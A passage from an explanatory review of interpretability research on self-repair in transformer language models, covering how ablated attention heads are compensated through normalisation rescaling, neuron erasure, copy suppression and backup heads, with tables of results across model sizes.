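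The second row of the table below is their example. The other rows use invented numbers to show what other results the formula can give.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | nothing made up for the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | later changes made up 60% of the loss |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | later changes made up more than the loss |
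| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | later components also did worse |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | later changes partly restored a harmful contribution |

The last two rows have the same self-repair value but opposite meanings, so the value can't be interpreted without the sign of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call the fourth case "downstream breakage" and leave it aside. The formula also gives only a net result. If some later components compensate and others break, their effects can cancel, so a value near zero doesn't mean that nothing happened.

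The models included three from the Pythia family (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, Rushing and Nanda usually used a million tokens of text. Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect cases where the head had little direct effect. For the main comparison, they therefore kept, for each head, only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest.

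On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair. Because of the filter, this result describes heads when they are most active, not their average behaviour. But Rushing and Nanda also averaged over the full million tokens in Pythia-1B, and for many heads the logit still fell by less than the direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final normalisation step could have made up the difference.

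Repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss after ablation, and the amount of repair varied greatly. In Pythia-410M, some heads showed clear repair on average but very different amounts from one token to the next. For other heads, including one with a considerable direct effect, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much ablation would change the logit. On some tokens, repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. Later components therefore do not repair a fixed share, such as 70%, of the loss of any late head.

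Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage to compare with McGrath and colleagues' 70%, because dividing self-repair by the direct effect produces enormous values when the direct effect is near zero, and a few of these can dominate an average. They tried restricting the sample and capping each token's percentage, but the result then depended heavily on those choices. A fitted slope avoids the division, but it makes little sense for heads whose points don't lie near a line.

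Another limitation, which Rushing and Nanda acknowledge, is that the formula covers only the repair of direct effects. For example, the IOI heads that steer the name movers' attention act through other heads and have little direct effect of their own. Ablating one therefore lowers the logit by far more than its direct effect, and the formula gives a negative number. The number would still be negative if another part of the network had taken over half of that head's job.

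### Why ablation can still find circuits

Rushing and Nanda think that later components, by hiding part of every loss, do only limited harm to the method of finding circuits by ablating components and watching the output. The search only has to decide which components belong in a circuit, and doesn't need the exact effect of each. A few components usually matter far more than all the others, so they still stand out when later components hide a good part of their effect.

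Suppose four heads have direct effects of 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. If later components compensate for 70% of every loss, ablation gives drops of 0.9, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.003, and the heads stay in the same order. A researcher who lowered the threshold for inclusion would find the same heads. McGrath and colleagues, who noticed the Hydra effect while trying to build automated searches, make a similar point about those searches. Ranking components by total effect misrepresents how the intact model works, but the ranking retains some information because repair is typically incomplete.

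The argument holds only if repair is incomplete and fairly even across heads. If repair occurred only for the head with a direct effect of 0.5, removing that head would cause a drop of 0.15, less than the 0.3 drop from removing the other head. A threshold of 0.2 would then keep the weaker head and discard the stronger one. Rushing and Nanda concede that borderline components can be misclassified this way, and that repair may be complete or even excessive on narrow sets of prompts.

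Researchers mostly study circuits on such narrow sets. The 5% drop in IOI came from removing the three heads that do most of the copying, and a search that treated them as a single group could easily have left them out of the circuit. Evidence that repair is incomplete on average across general text therefore gives only weak reassurance about a particular circuit. It would be safer to measure direct effects as well as ablation effects and look for components where the two disagree.

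### Larger and newer models

IOI is also the task with the best measurements across model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found name-mover heads and much the same overall procedure in Pythia models of different sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the particular heads doing a job could change during training. This similarity makes it reasonable to compare what happens across model sizes when name-mover heads fail.

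Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made that comparison in six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. They aimed to remove the same direct contribution from every model, a little over 0.8 logits. To do this, they ranked the heads that retrieve the right name from the sentence and zeroed them one after another, weakening the last one only partly where necessary. Removing ten heads from each model would not have been a fair test, because ten heads contribute much more in some models than in others. They then measured how far the right name's lead fell on 2,000 new prompts. The share repaired in the table is the removed contribution minus the fall, divided by the removed contribution.

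| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Share repaired | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the lead grew slightly after the ablation, so an ordinary ablation study would have made these heads look useless or mildly harmful. In the largest two models, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. Most of the change happens abruptly, between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. There is only one trained model at each size, so the jump might fall elsewhere in a second training run.

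The last column shows what happened when Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their normal outputs. In the 12-billion-parameter model this raised the fall from 0.58 to 1.02, which means that the large model had not lost its compensating responses. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the fall with frozen heads was twice the contribution removed. Later components evidently depended on the ablated heads and did worse without them, and the responding heads normally cover for much of that as well. A low share of repair can therefore be the net result of strong compensation and strong breakage. (At 1.4 billion parameters the freezing also reduced the removed contribution slightly, to 0.71, so that row is less reliable.)

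The share of damage that a network repairs also depends on how much damage is done. When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten heads from each model, the smallest model repaired about 80% of the damage and the largest 29%, but the contribution removed also varied across models, from 1.3 to 3.7 logits.

Damaging parts of a network without removing them produced the same kind of response. Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights with less precision. Gupta and colleagues applied a deliberately crude 4-bit version to ten heads in the smallest Pythia model. Those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, yet the lead fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding method, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest,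 which makes the trend less likely to be peculiar to Pythia.

By contrast, average repair stayed near zero when half of the Pythia models' heads were zeroed at random. This shows that a network doesn't compensate for all damage, but not that compensation is specific to the name-retrieving heads, because random pruning also removes many of the heads that might have compensated.

The size trend can't predict another model's repair rate. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues tested restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while the Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32%. The two experiments differed in the task, the replacement value, and whether they removed entire layers or selected heads. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

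Results for other kinds of heads are less settled. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks don't compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models and describes GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large as the extreme cases of compensation. Both have fewer than a billion parameters, so this result doesn't contradict the Pythia trend. It may not contradict Rushing and Nanda either, because when ablating a group of heads does little damage, other heads may have reacted or may have been doing the same work all along.

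Further training can change how much a single model repairs itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's formula to name-mover head 9.9 while fine-tuning a model on IOI. Self-repair grew steadily with training and then shifted abruptly. The evidence is preliminary and comes from one head, but it suggests that a measurement made before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

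Among more recent models, Gupta and colleagues found compensation on IOI in Llama 3.1 8B. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found it in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. The base versions of those four models responded in the same way, so instruction tuning did not create or remove the effect.

There is little evidence from models above that size. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. They identified 45 attention heads and MLP layers that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter, then replaced each one's output with its output on a question with a different answer. The two with the largest direct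 effects had much smaller total effects, which is what self-repair would produce. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later components might reduce logits that were too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have caused unintended effects. Elsewhere they suspected backup behaviour, but they did not test for it by comparing the later components before and after the swap.

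The largest model with a published figure for the share of damage repaired seems to be the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, on a single task. On general text, the largest model measured is Llama-7B. All of these models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, so it is unknown how much repair occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. All the experiments also score the prediction of a single token. A model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it answers has more chances to recover from an ablation, which these measurements would not detect.

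## What produces the compensation?

The last-layer attention heads of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, even though only the final normalisation step comes after them. This does not fit Rushing and Nanda's expectation that later attention heads and MLP layers would do nearly all of the compensating.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, S is smaller, so the outputs of the other components have a larger effect on the logits.

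Removing a head usually does shorten the stream. Let h be the head's output and o the sum of everything else in the stream. Then

squared length with the head = |o|² + 2(o·h) + |h|²

squared length without it = |o|².

Removing the head's output, h, shortens the residual stream unless h points well away from the rest of the stream, o. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components' outputs tend to be correlated, especially on tokens where the head strongly boosts the correct answer, because other components probably boost it too. The correlation need not be strong. If o has length 10, h has length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.15, the full stream has length √104, or about 10.2. Removing the head reduces the length to 10, so S falls by about 2%.

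Now let u be the direction that gives the correct token's logit, so that logit = (o + h)·u / S. Suppose ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the scale factor from S to S′, and nothing else changes. The new logit is (o + h + Δh)·u / S′. The direct effect of the ablation, which uses the old scale factor, is ΔDE = Δh·u / S. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

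change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged. If the logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.23, nearly half of the 0.5 removed, though no other component has changed its output. A 2% change has this much effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is 24 times the head's contribution.

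The logits of wrong tokens grow by the same factor. If the best wrong token has a logit of 2 and the head didn't affect it, the correct token's lead falls from 10 to 9.69, so rescaling restores only 0.19 of the lead. Multiplying every logit by the same factor can't change their order. Rescaling can therefore make a drop in a logit look small, but it can't restore a correct answer on a test that counts only the top token.

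Rushing and Nanda measured how often the scale factor falls when head 11.2 in Pythia-160M is ablated, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The factor fell (S/S′ was above 1) on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The algebra above suggests that this order reflects the size of what each method puts back into the stream. Zero ablation puts back nothing, a mean output tends to be short because differences between prompts cancel, and a resampled output has its full length. Zeroing another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. But the type of ablation doesn't always matter. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three types changed the scale by similar amounts.

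Rushing and Nanda's estimate of how much normalisation contributes to self-repair is rough. They took each head's total self-repair, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. On the tokens where each head mattered most, that remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. Because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, the average could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair in their summary, but calculate it as a share of the direct effect in their appendix. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

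Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation played a much smaller role in their four instruction-tuned models, accounting for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they set one or two neurons to the values they take on a paired statement, which probably changes the stream's length far less than replacing a whole head with unrelated output. They also scored the gap between "true" and "false" answers, which rescaling affects less than it affects a single large logit. Researchers can exclude this mechanism by holding the scale factor at its original value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda recommend.

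### Erasure by MLP neurons

Other self-repair occurs because later components partly cancelled the ablated component's effect. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component reads this and adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. The early component's direct effect is x, since that measure ignores the later component. If a researcher zeroes the early component, the later one's −0.7x disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drove both, the −0.7x would remain after the ablation and the logit would fall by x.

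McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to contrast erasure with replacement. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f depends on x. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With replacement, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise, so y equals u both normally and when x is set to zero. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases, so an ablation alone can't distinguish a component whose work never reaches the output from one that the network can replace.

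Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so the layer's total alone would not have revealed the erasure.

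A few neurons can restore a lot of an ablated head's direct effect. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the single most compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. But Rushing and Nanda picked that neuron separately for each token after seeing the results, and picking the largest of 11,008 changes will always turn up some large ones. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer change slightly, with many of the changes cancelling out, so the largest few can add up to more than the layer's total compensation. The neurons that compensate most also vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

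Erasure is also widespread in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers (each an attention layer together with its MLP layer) write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity averaging about −0.2. For random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B uses, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

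To check that a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost linearly with the scaling. When they removed the output entirely, some of the layers that followed wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which goes beyond anti-erasure and looks more like replacement. They warn that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible.

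This opposition was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last token, and the next might remove two of them. The researchers did not test this idea directly. If it is right, erasure is useful in ordinary processing, and the compensation seen after ablation is a side effect. Erasure can't be the only source of compensation, because GPT-2 models compensate for ablations without showing this opposition between adjacent layers.

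### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right name. They speculated that such heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what head 10.7 does on text in general.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output for each token in the vocabulary, and in 84.7% of cases, attending to a token put it among the ten most suppressed. When they removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output, 76.9% of the head's effect on the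 model's predictions remained.

The same mechanism produces self-repair in IOI. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 push it back down. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads attend to her name less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues found that these two heads accounted for 39% of the total change in the direct effects of all later attention heads. That total leaves out any compensation by other parts of the model.

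Copy suppression can itself be repaired. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the copied token is still strongly predicted when head 11.10 reads the residual stream, so 11.10 often suppresses that token instead.

Researchers haven't settled why training produces such heads, but the explanations McDougall and colleagues consider don't involve surviving damage. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most of the model's other heads have the opposite effect, so it may exist to limit confidence. Alternatively, it may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, found that heads which favour a model's stored facts over false statements in the prompt do so by suppressing copies in general, which suggests that copy suppression matters beyond IOI.

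### Many layers that can do the same job

Backup heads need a different explanation, because they compensate by promoting the right name more rather than suppressing it less. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a provisional guess at the next token held in the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head that can copy the name does so, and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal stays in the stream and a later head responds by copying the name.

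Several observations fit the idea of a "done" signal. On general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact, so they aren't merely spares. They also start copying names in IOI when they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it, though this test amounts to zeroing everything in between and so has the weaknesses of zero ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. It is unclear what carries the signal. For most backup heads, removing the direction that represents the right name from the name movers' output made little difference, so these heads must be responding to something else in that output.

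Rushing and Nanda also fed some heads their own output. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less in proportion to how much of its output they added, which again suggests a "done" signal. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some showed a mix of both responses.

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. This objection is less certain because larger GPT-2 models have been reported to compensate for lost induction heads. Some jobs also depend on several heads working in sequence, such as steering the name movers' attention in IOI, and it is hard to see how each of many layers could do such a job independently. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are too basic to need spare heads and that others would take too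 many resources to duplicate. That may be true, but a hypothesis that allows both exceptions is difficult to refute unless it specifies beforehand which tasks they cover.

### Why would training produce this?

Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, and anti-erasure follows from erasure. Both can occur without training having prepared the network for damage, and erasure may be useful in its own right. Replacement by backup heads is more puzzling because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, it protects against ablations the model will never encounter in use, which looks like a waste of parameters.

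Dropout during training could explain why networks learn to compensate, but the Hydra effect shows that compensation can arise without it. It is unclear whether dropout contributes. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. That difference may have another cause, because Pythia uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to produce logits, and one proposed explanation for copy suppression depends on GPT-2's shared matrix. The opposition between adjacent layers was missing from GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout. Dropout might therefore encourage copy suppression as a source of compensation but discourage opposition between layers.

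McGrath and colleagues offer "natural dropout" as an alternative explanation. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, so a network that could cover for the loss would do better during training, even if the ability had no use afterwards. They also mention a suggestion that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, might be responsible.

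Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied whether a network can learn to recover from damage it has never seen, though they corrupted the input instead of the network. They trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences such as "46, 47, 49, 52", using only correct sequences. At test time they replaced some numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact, and counted how often the model still gave the right next number.

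They then disabled four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer of the ten-layer model by making each of those heads attend equally to all the tokens so far. The table gives accuracy averaged over the choice of layer.

| Numbers corrupted | No heads disabled | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

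Garg and Beck conclude that recovery draws on what accumulates in the residual stream and doesn't depend on particular heads within a layer. The averages support a somewhat weaker claim, because they could hide one important layer among nine unimportant ones. The heads in other layers also remained active and may have compensated, and the disabled heads still passed on an average of the earlier tokens.

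Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. An arithmetic sequence repeats the same rule, so a model can often recover by using the undamaged numbers, whereas a model with an ablated head needs another component to do that head's work. The result also can't show whether models would recover without dropout training. Although the models never saw a corrupted sequence in training, Garg and Beck used a dropout rate of 0.1, which exposed them to missing internal activity throughout.

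## Does compensation start after the damage, or was it there before?

In erasure, the later component was already at work before the damage, although the word "compensation" suggests that it starts doing something new afterwards. The toy model of McGrath and colleagues, y = x + f, can represent both erasure and replacement. For erasure, f = −x; for replacement, f is 0 when x equals the input u, and u otherwise.

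Setting x to zero raises f by u in both versions, from −u to 0 in the first and from 0 to u in the second. A researcher who recorded only the rise couldn't tell a permanent response from a switch. Measuring f in the intact network would distinguish these two versions, but it wouldn't distinguish the switch from a third function, f = u − x. This function is also 0 in the intact network and u after the deletion, yet it responds in proportion to any change in x.

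| Value of x | f = −x | Switch | f = u − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (intact) | −u | 0 | 0 |
| u/2 | −u/2 | u | u/2 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | u | u |

The last two columns differ only in the middle row, so the experiment has to disturb x less than deleting it completely would. The nearly linear opposition between adjacent layers and Rushing and Nanda's experiment, which fed a head its own output, had already suggested that responses are gradual.

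### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues built a scale for such partial disturbances. They start from two statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and a component whose output differs between them. Let a be its output on the statement being tested, a′ its output on the partner, m the midpoint of the two, and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the output with a value v then amounts to a dose of

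λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The dose is the strength of the component's signal relative to normal. It is +1 when the component keeps its normal output (no intervention), 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the component takes its partner's output (full inversion). A negative dose means that the signal favours the wrong answer.

Component A from the true-or-false example outputs 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. For a true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −2. Mean ablation sets the output to 4, a dose of 0, and full inversion sets it to 3, a dose of −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (−2) = −4, which is four times the normal signal in favour of the wrong answer. For a false statement, Δ is +2, so zero ablation gives a dose of +4, four times the normal signal in favour of the right answer. Both doses favour "false", which is why zero ablation made the model call everything false with near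 certainty. Resampling gives a dose of +1 or −1 at random. If 90% of the statements are true, the mean is 4.8, and mean ablation gives a dose of +0.8 on true statements and −0.8 on false ones.

Now suppose that a later component R reads A's output and adds 0.2 − 0.6λ to the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

| Replacement for A's output | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement | R's contribution, true statement | R's contribution, false statement |
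|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | +1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| mean | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| partner's output | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| zero | −4 | +4 | 2.6 | −2.2 |

R followed the same rule throughout, and its output already depended on A before the ablation. But a researcher who zero-ablated A and looked only at true statements would report that R had compensated by 3.0 logits, while on false statements R would seem to have added 1.8 logits of damage.

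### The test in four models

Ahmad and colleagues measure a later component's contribution at a given dose in two steps. They first set the earlier component to that dose on both statements of the pair. At a dose of ½, for instance, A would output 4.5 on the true statement and 3.5 on the false one. With A held there, they replace R's output on one statement with its output on the partner and record how far the right answer's lead falls. That fall, E, is R's contribution, including its effects through components after it. E is positive when R supports the right answer and negative when R opposes it.

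Their proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the part of the earlier component's signal that reaches the answer through R, and "own" is what R contributes when that signal is absent. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. In the toy example, the replacement swaps R's contribution for its negative, so E is twice that contribution, or 0.4 − 1.2λ. The slope is negative, so R is a counterweight.

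Ahmad and colleagues measured the four instruction-tuned models mentioned earlier at the token where each outputs its verdict on a statement. For each model, they kept between 478 and 598 pairs of statements in which the model classified both correctly. One or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's output on one statement with its output on the other statement in the pair cut the right answer's lead by 53% to 57%.

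Ahmad and colleagues then chose directions whose output raises or lowers the logits of words about truth and falsity, such as "lie" or "genuine". They used only the weights to choose them, before running any dose experiment. Of these directions, 81 came after a core neuron and could respond to it. They fitted a line to each one at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then froze the lines and tested them at +½ and −½.

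| Model | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained at the unseen doses | E of a leading counterweight, intact | The same at full inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | −2.14 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | −5.74 | −1.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | −1.52 | 0.07 |

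Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The counterweights in the last two columns (summed over both statements of a pair) all pushed against the right answer in the intact model. At full inversion, they pushed toward it in three of the four models, because they still pushed against the core, which now pushed toward the wrong answer.

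The slopes also have some basis in the weights. The more closely a direction's input weights align with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the models. But this alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative, and it correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope. It also wouldn't rule out a switch, since a switch would be in the weights too.

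The responses level off past full inversion, so the law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. A real component would therefore probably not reach the 2.6 in the toy table.

Every ablation gives each prompt a dose, but the law alone doesn't predict how much compensation an ordinary ablation study will record on each kind of prompt. The fitted lines assume the same dose on both statements of a pair, while zero ablation gave −4 on one and +4 on the other. An appendix to the study shows that under any constant replacement the core's part of E cancels, which leaves only "own". In the toy example, E is 0.4 after zero ablation, as it is after mean ablation, even though R's contributions on the two statements are 2.6 and −2.2.

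### The IOI heads

The same group also tested the law on GPT-2 small with the John-and-Mary task, for which earlier researchers had chosen the components. They took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five of Wang and colleagues' backup name movers.

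Copy suppression by head 10.7 accounts for most of the result. That head has a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of the five backup heads add up to −0.31. Head 10.7 was already known to counteract the name movers in the intact model, so only the backup heads' smaller slopes are new evidence.

Two of the three exceptions barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers set head 10.7 along with the name movers. The name movers had apparently been affecting 11.10 mostly through 10.7.

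The count of seven also depends somewhat on the method. In this experiment, the value swapped into each head came from the undisturbed model. When it came from the disturbed model, as in the true-or-false task, all ten heads qualified. Leaving out the measurement at a dose of +1 instead disqualified two of the later heads.

### Could some components still be switches?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has one explanation, "a gain already present before any ablation". For the directions they tested, there is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. The unseen doses lay between doses already used for fitting, where almost any smooth curve would predict well, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The exact shape matters little here, because a gently curved response is still gradual and does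 not switch on suddenly.

Averaging matters more, because each line shows the mean over hundreds of pairs. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still rise smoothly. Plots for single pairs would help show whether components switch on abruptly or gradually.

The search could also have missed components that switch on after an ablation because of the directions it used. For example, a spare component might write something that later layers turn into a verdict, without itself favouring any word about truth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that barely responds in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They also tested only one answer position in their main task, so the results provide little evidence about longer answers.

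One of the paper's own results would be consistent with compensation that switches on after damage. In Mistral, at the smaller doses, disturbing both core neurons together moved the opposing directions by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each neuron alone. Two independent linear responses would add up exactly. The paper's explanation is that the free neuron carries part of the signal when only the other is held, but a component that responds fully only when both neurons fail would produce the same pattern. Gemma showed no such excess at full inversion, where the joint effect was 0.43 logits and the separate effects summed to 0.47.

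### Gradual responses can still be replacements

Even if every response is gradual, the network may be doing more than ceasing to cancel its own signals. The functions f = −x and f = u − x have the same slope, but with the first, x never affected the output, while the second fully replaces x when x is removed. They differ in "own", which is 0 for the first and u for the second.

Both kinds seem to occur. For the leading counterweight in each of the four models, "own" is negative, so the counterweight still opposes the right answer when the core carries no signal. Removing the core's signal only weakens that opposition. But one Mistral neuron has a fitted contribution of 0.095 − 0.093λ, which is almost zero in the intact model and 0.095 logits at a dose of 0. This neuron acts as a small backup that the core's signal normally suppresses. Its response is correctly called "already present", but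 the neuron is still a backup even though it works gradually.

Gupta and colleagues divided self-repair in the John-and-Mary task into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other components, and normalisation. When they removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 of this, from copy-suppression heads that had subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest.

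The share of the repair that came from each source varied greatly across the Pythia models. With about 0.8 logits removed, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.58 of the 0.86 logits repaired in the 410-million-parameter model. It supplied none in the 1-billion-parameter model, where other heads added 1.11 logits and a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response. In the largest model, the total repair was only 0.27 logits, spread fairly evenly over all the sources.

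Weaker copy suppression is clearly a response that existed before the damage. The other responses could have existed before the damage or started after it, since heads that contribute more after an ablation may have been responding in proportion all along. The growth that Gong and colleagues found in 11 of 12 test cases is compatible with both possibilities.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues complicates the idea of a fixed link between two components. They hid the main heads' output from the backup heads but let every other component read it. The backup heads barely responded or responded slightly negatively, although they had responded clearly when the main heads were fully ablated. They must therefore react mainly to what other components do with the main heads' output. A slope between a main head and its backup may summarise a chain of components, and changing any of them could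 change the slope.

### Why 4.5% and 30% don't conflict

The two figures for normalisation are percentages of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues' upper limit of 4.5% is a share of the change in a responding neuron's contribution.

In the earlier example, a 2% amplification restored nearly half of what a head had contributed to the logit. The same amplification changes a counterweight's contribution from −0.4 to −0.408. This change is tiny, and it lowers the logit further because rescaling can't make a negative contribution positive. Ahmad and colleagues needed to rule out only this effect of rescaling on single components, because their claim is about how individual components respond.

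The check by Ahmad and colleagues was also narrow, covering one neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 50 pairs per model. The 4.5% comes from a dose of −7, and at full inversion the highest figure was 0.6%. Large doses can also lengthen the residual stream, and they say the result doesn't carry over to deletions, which Rushing and Nanda studied.

### What changes for someone reading an ablation result

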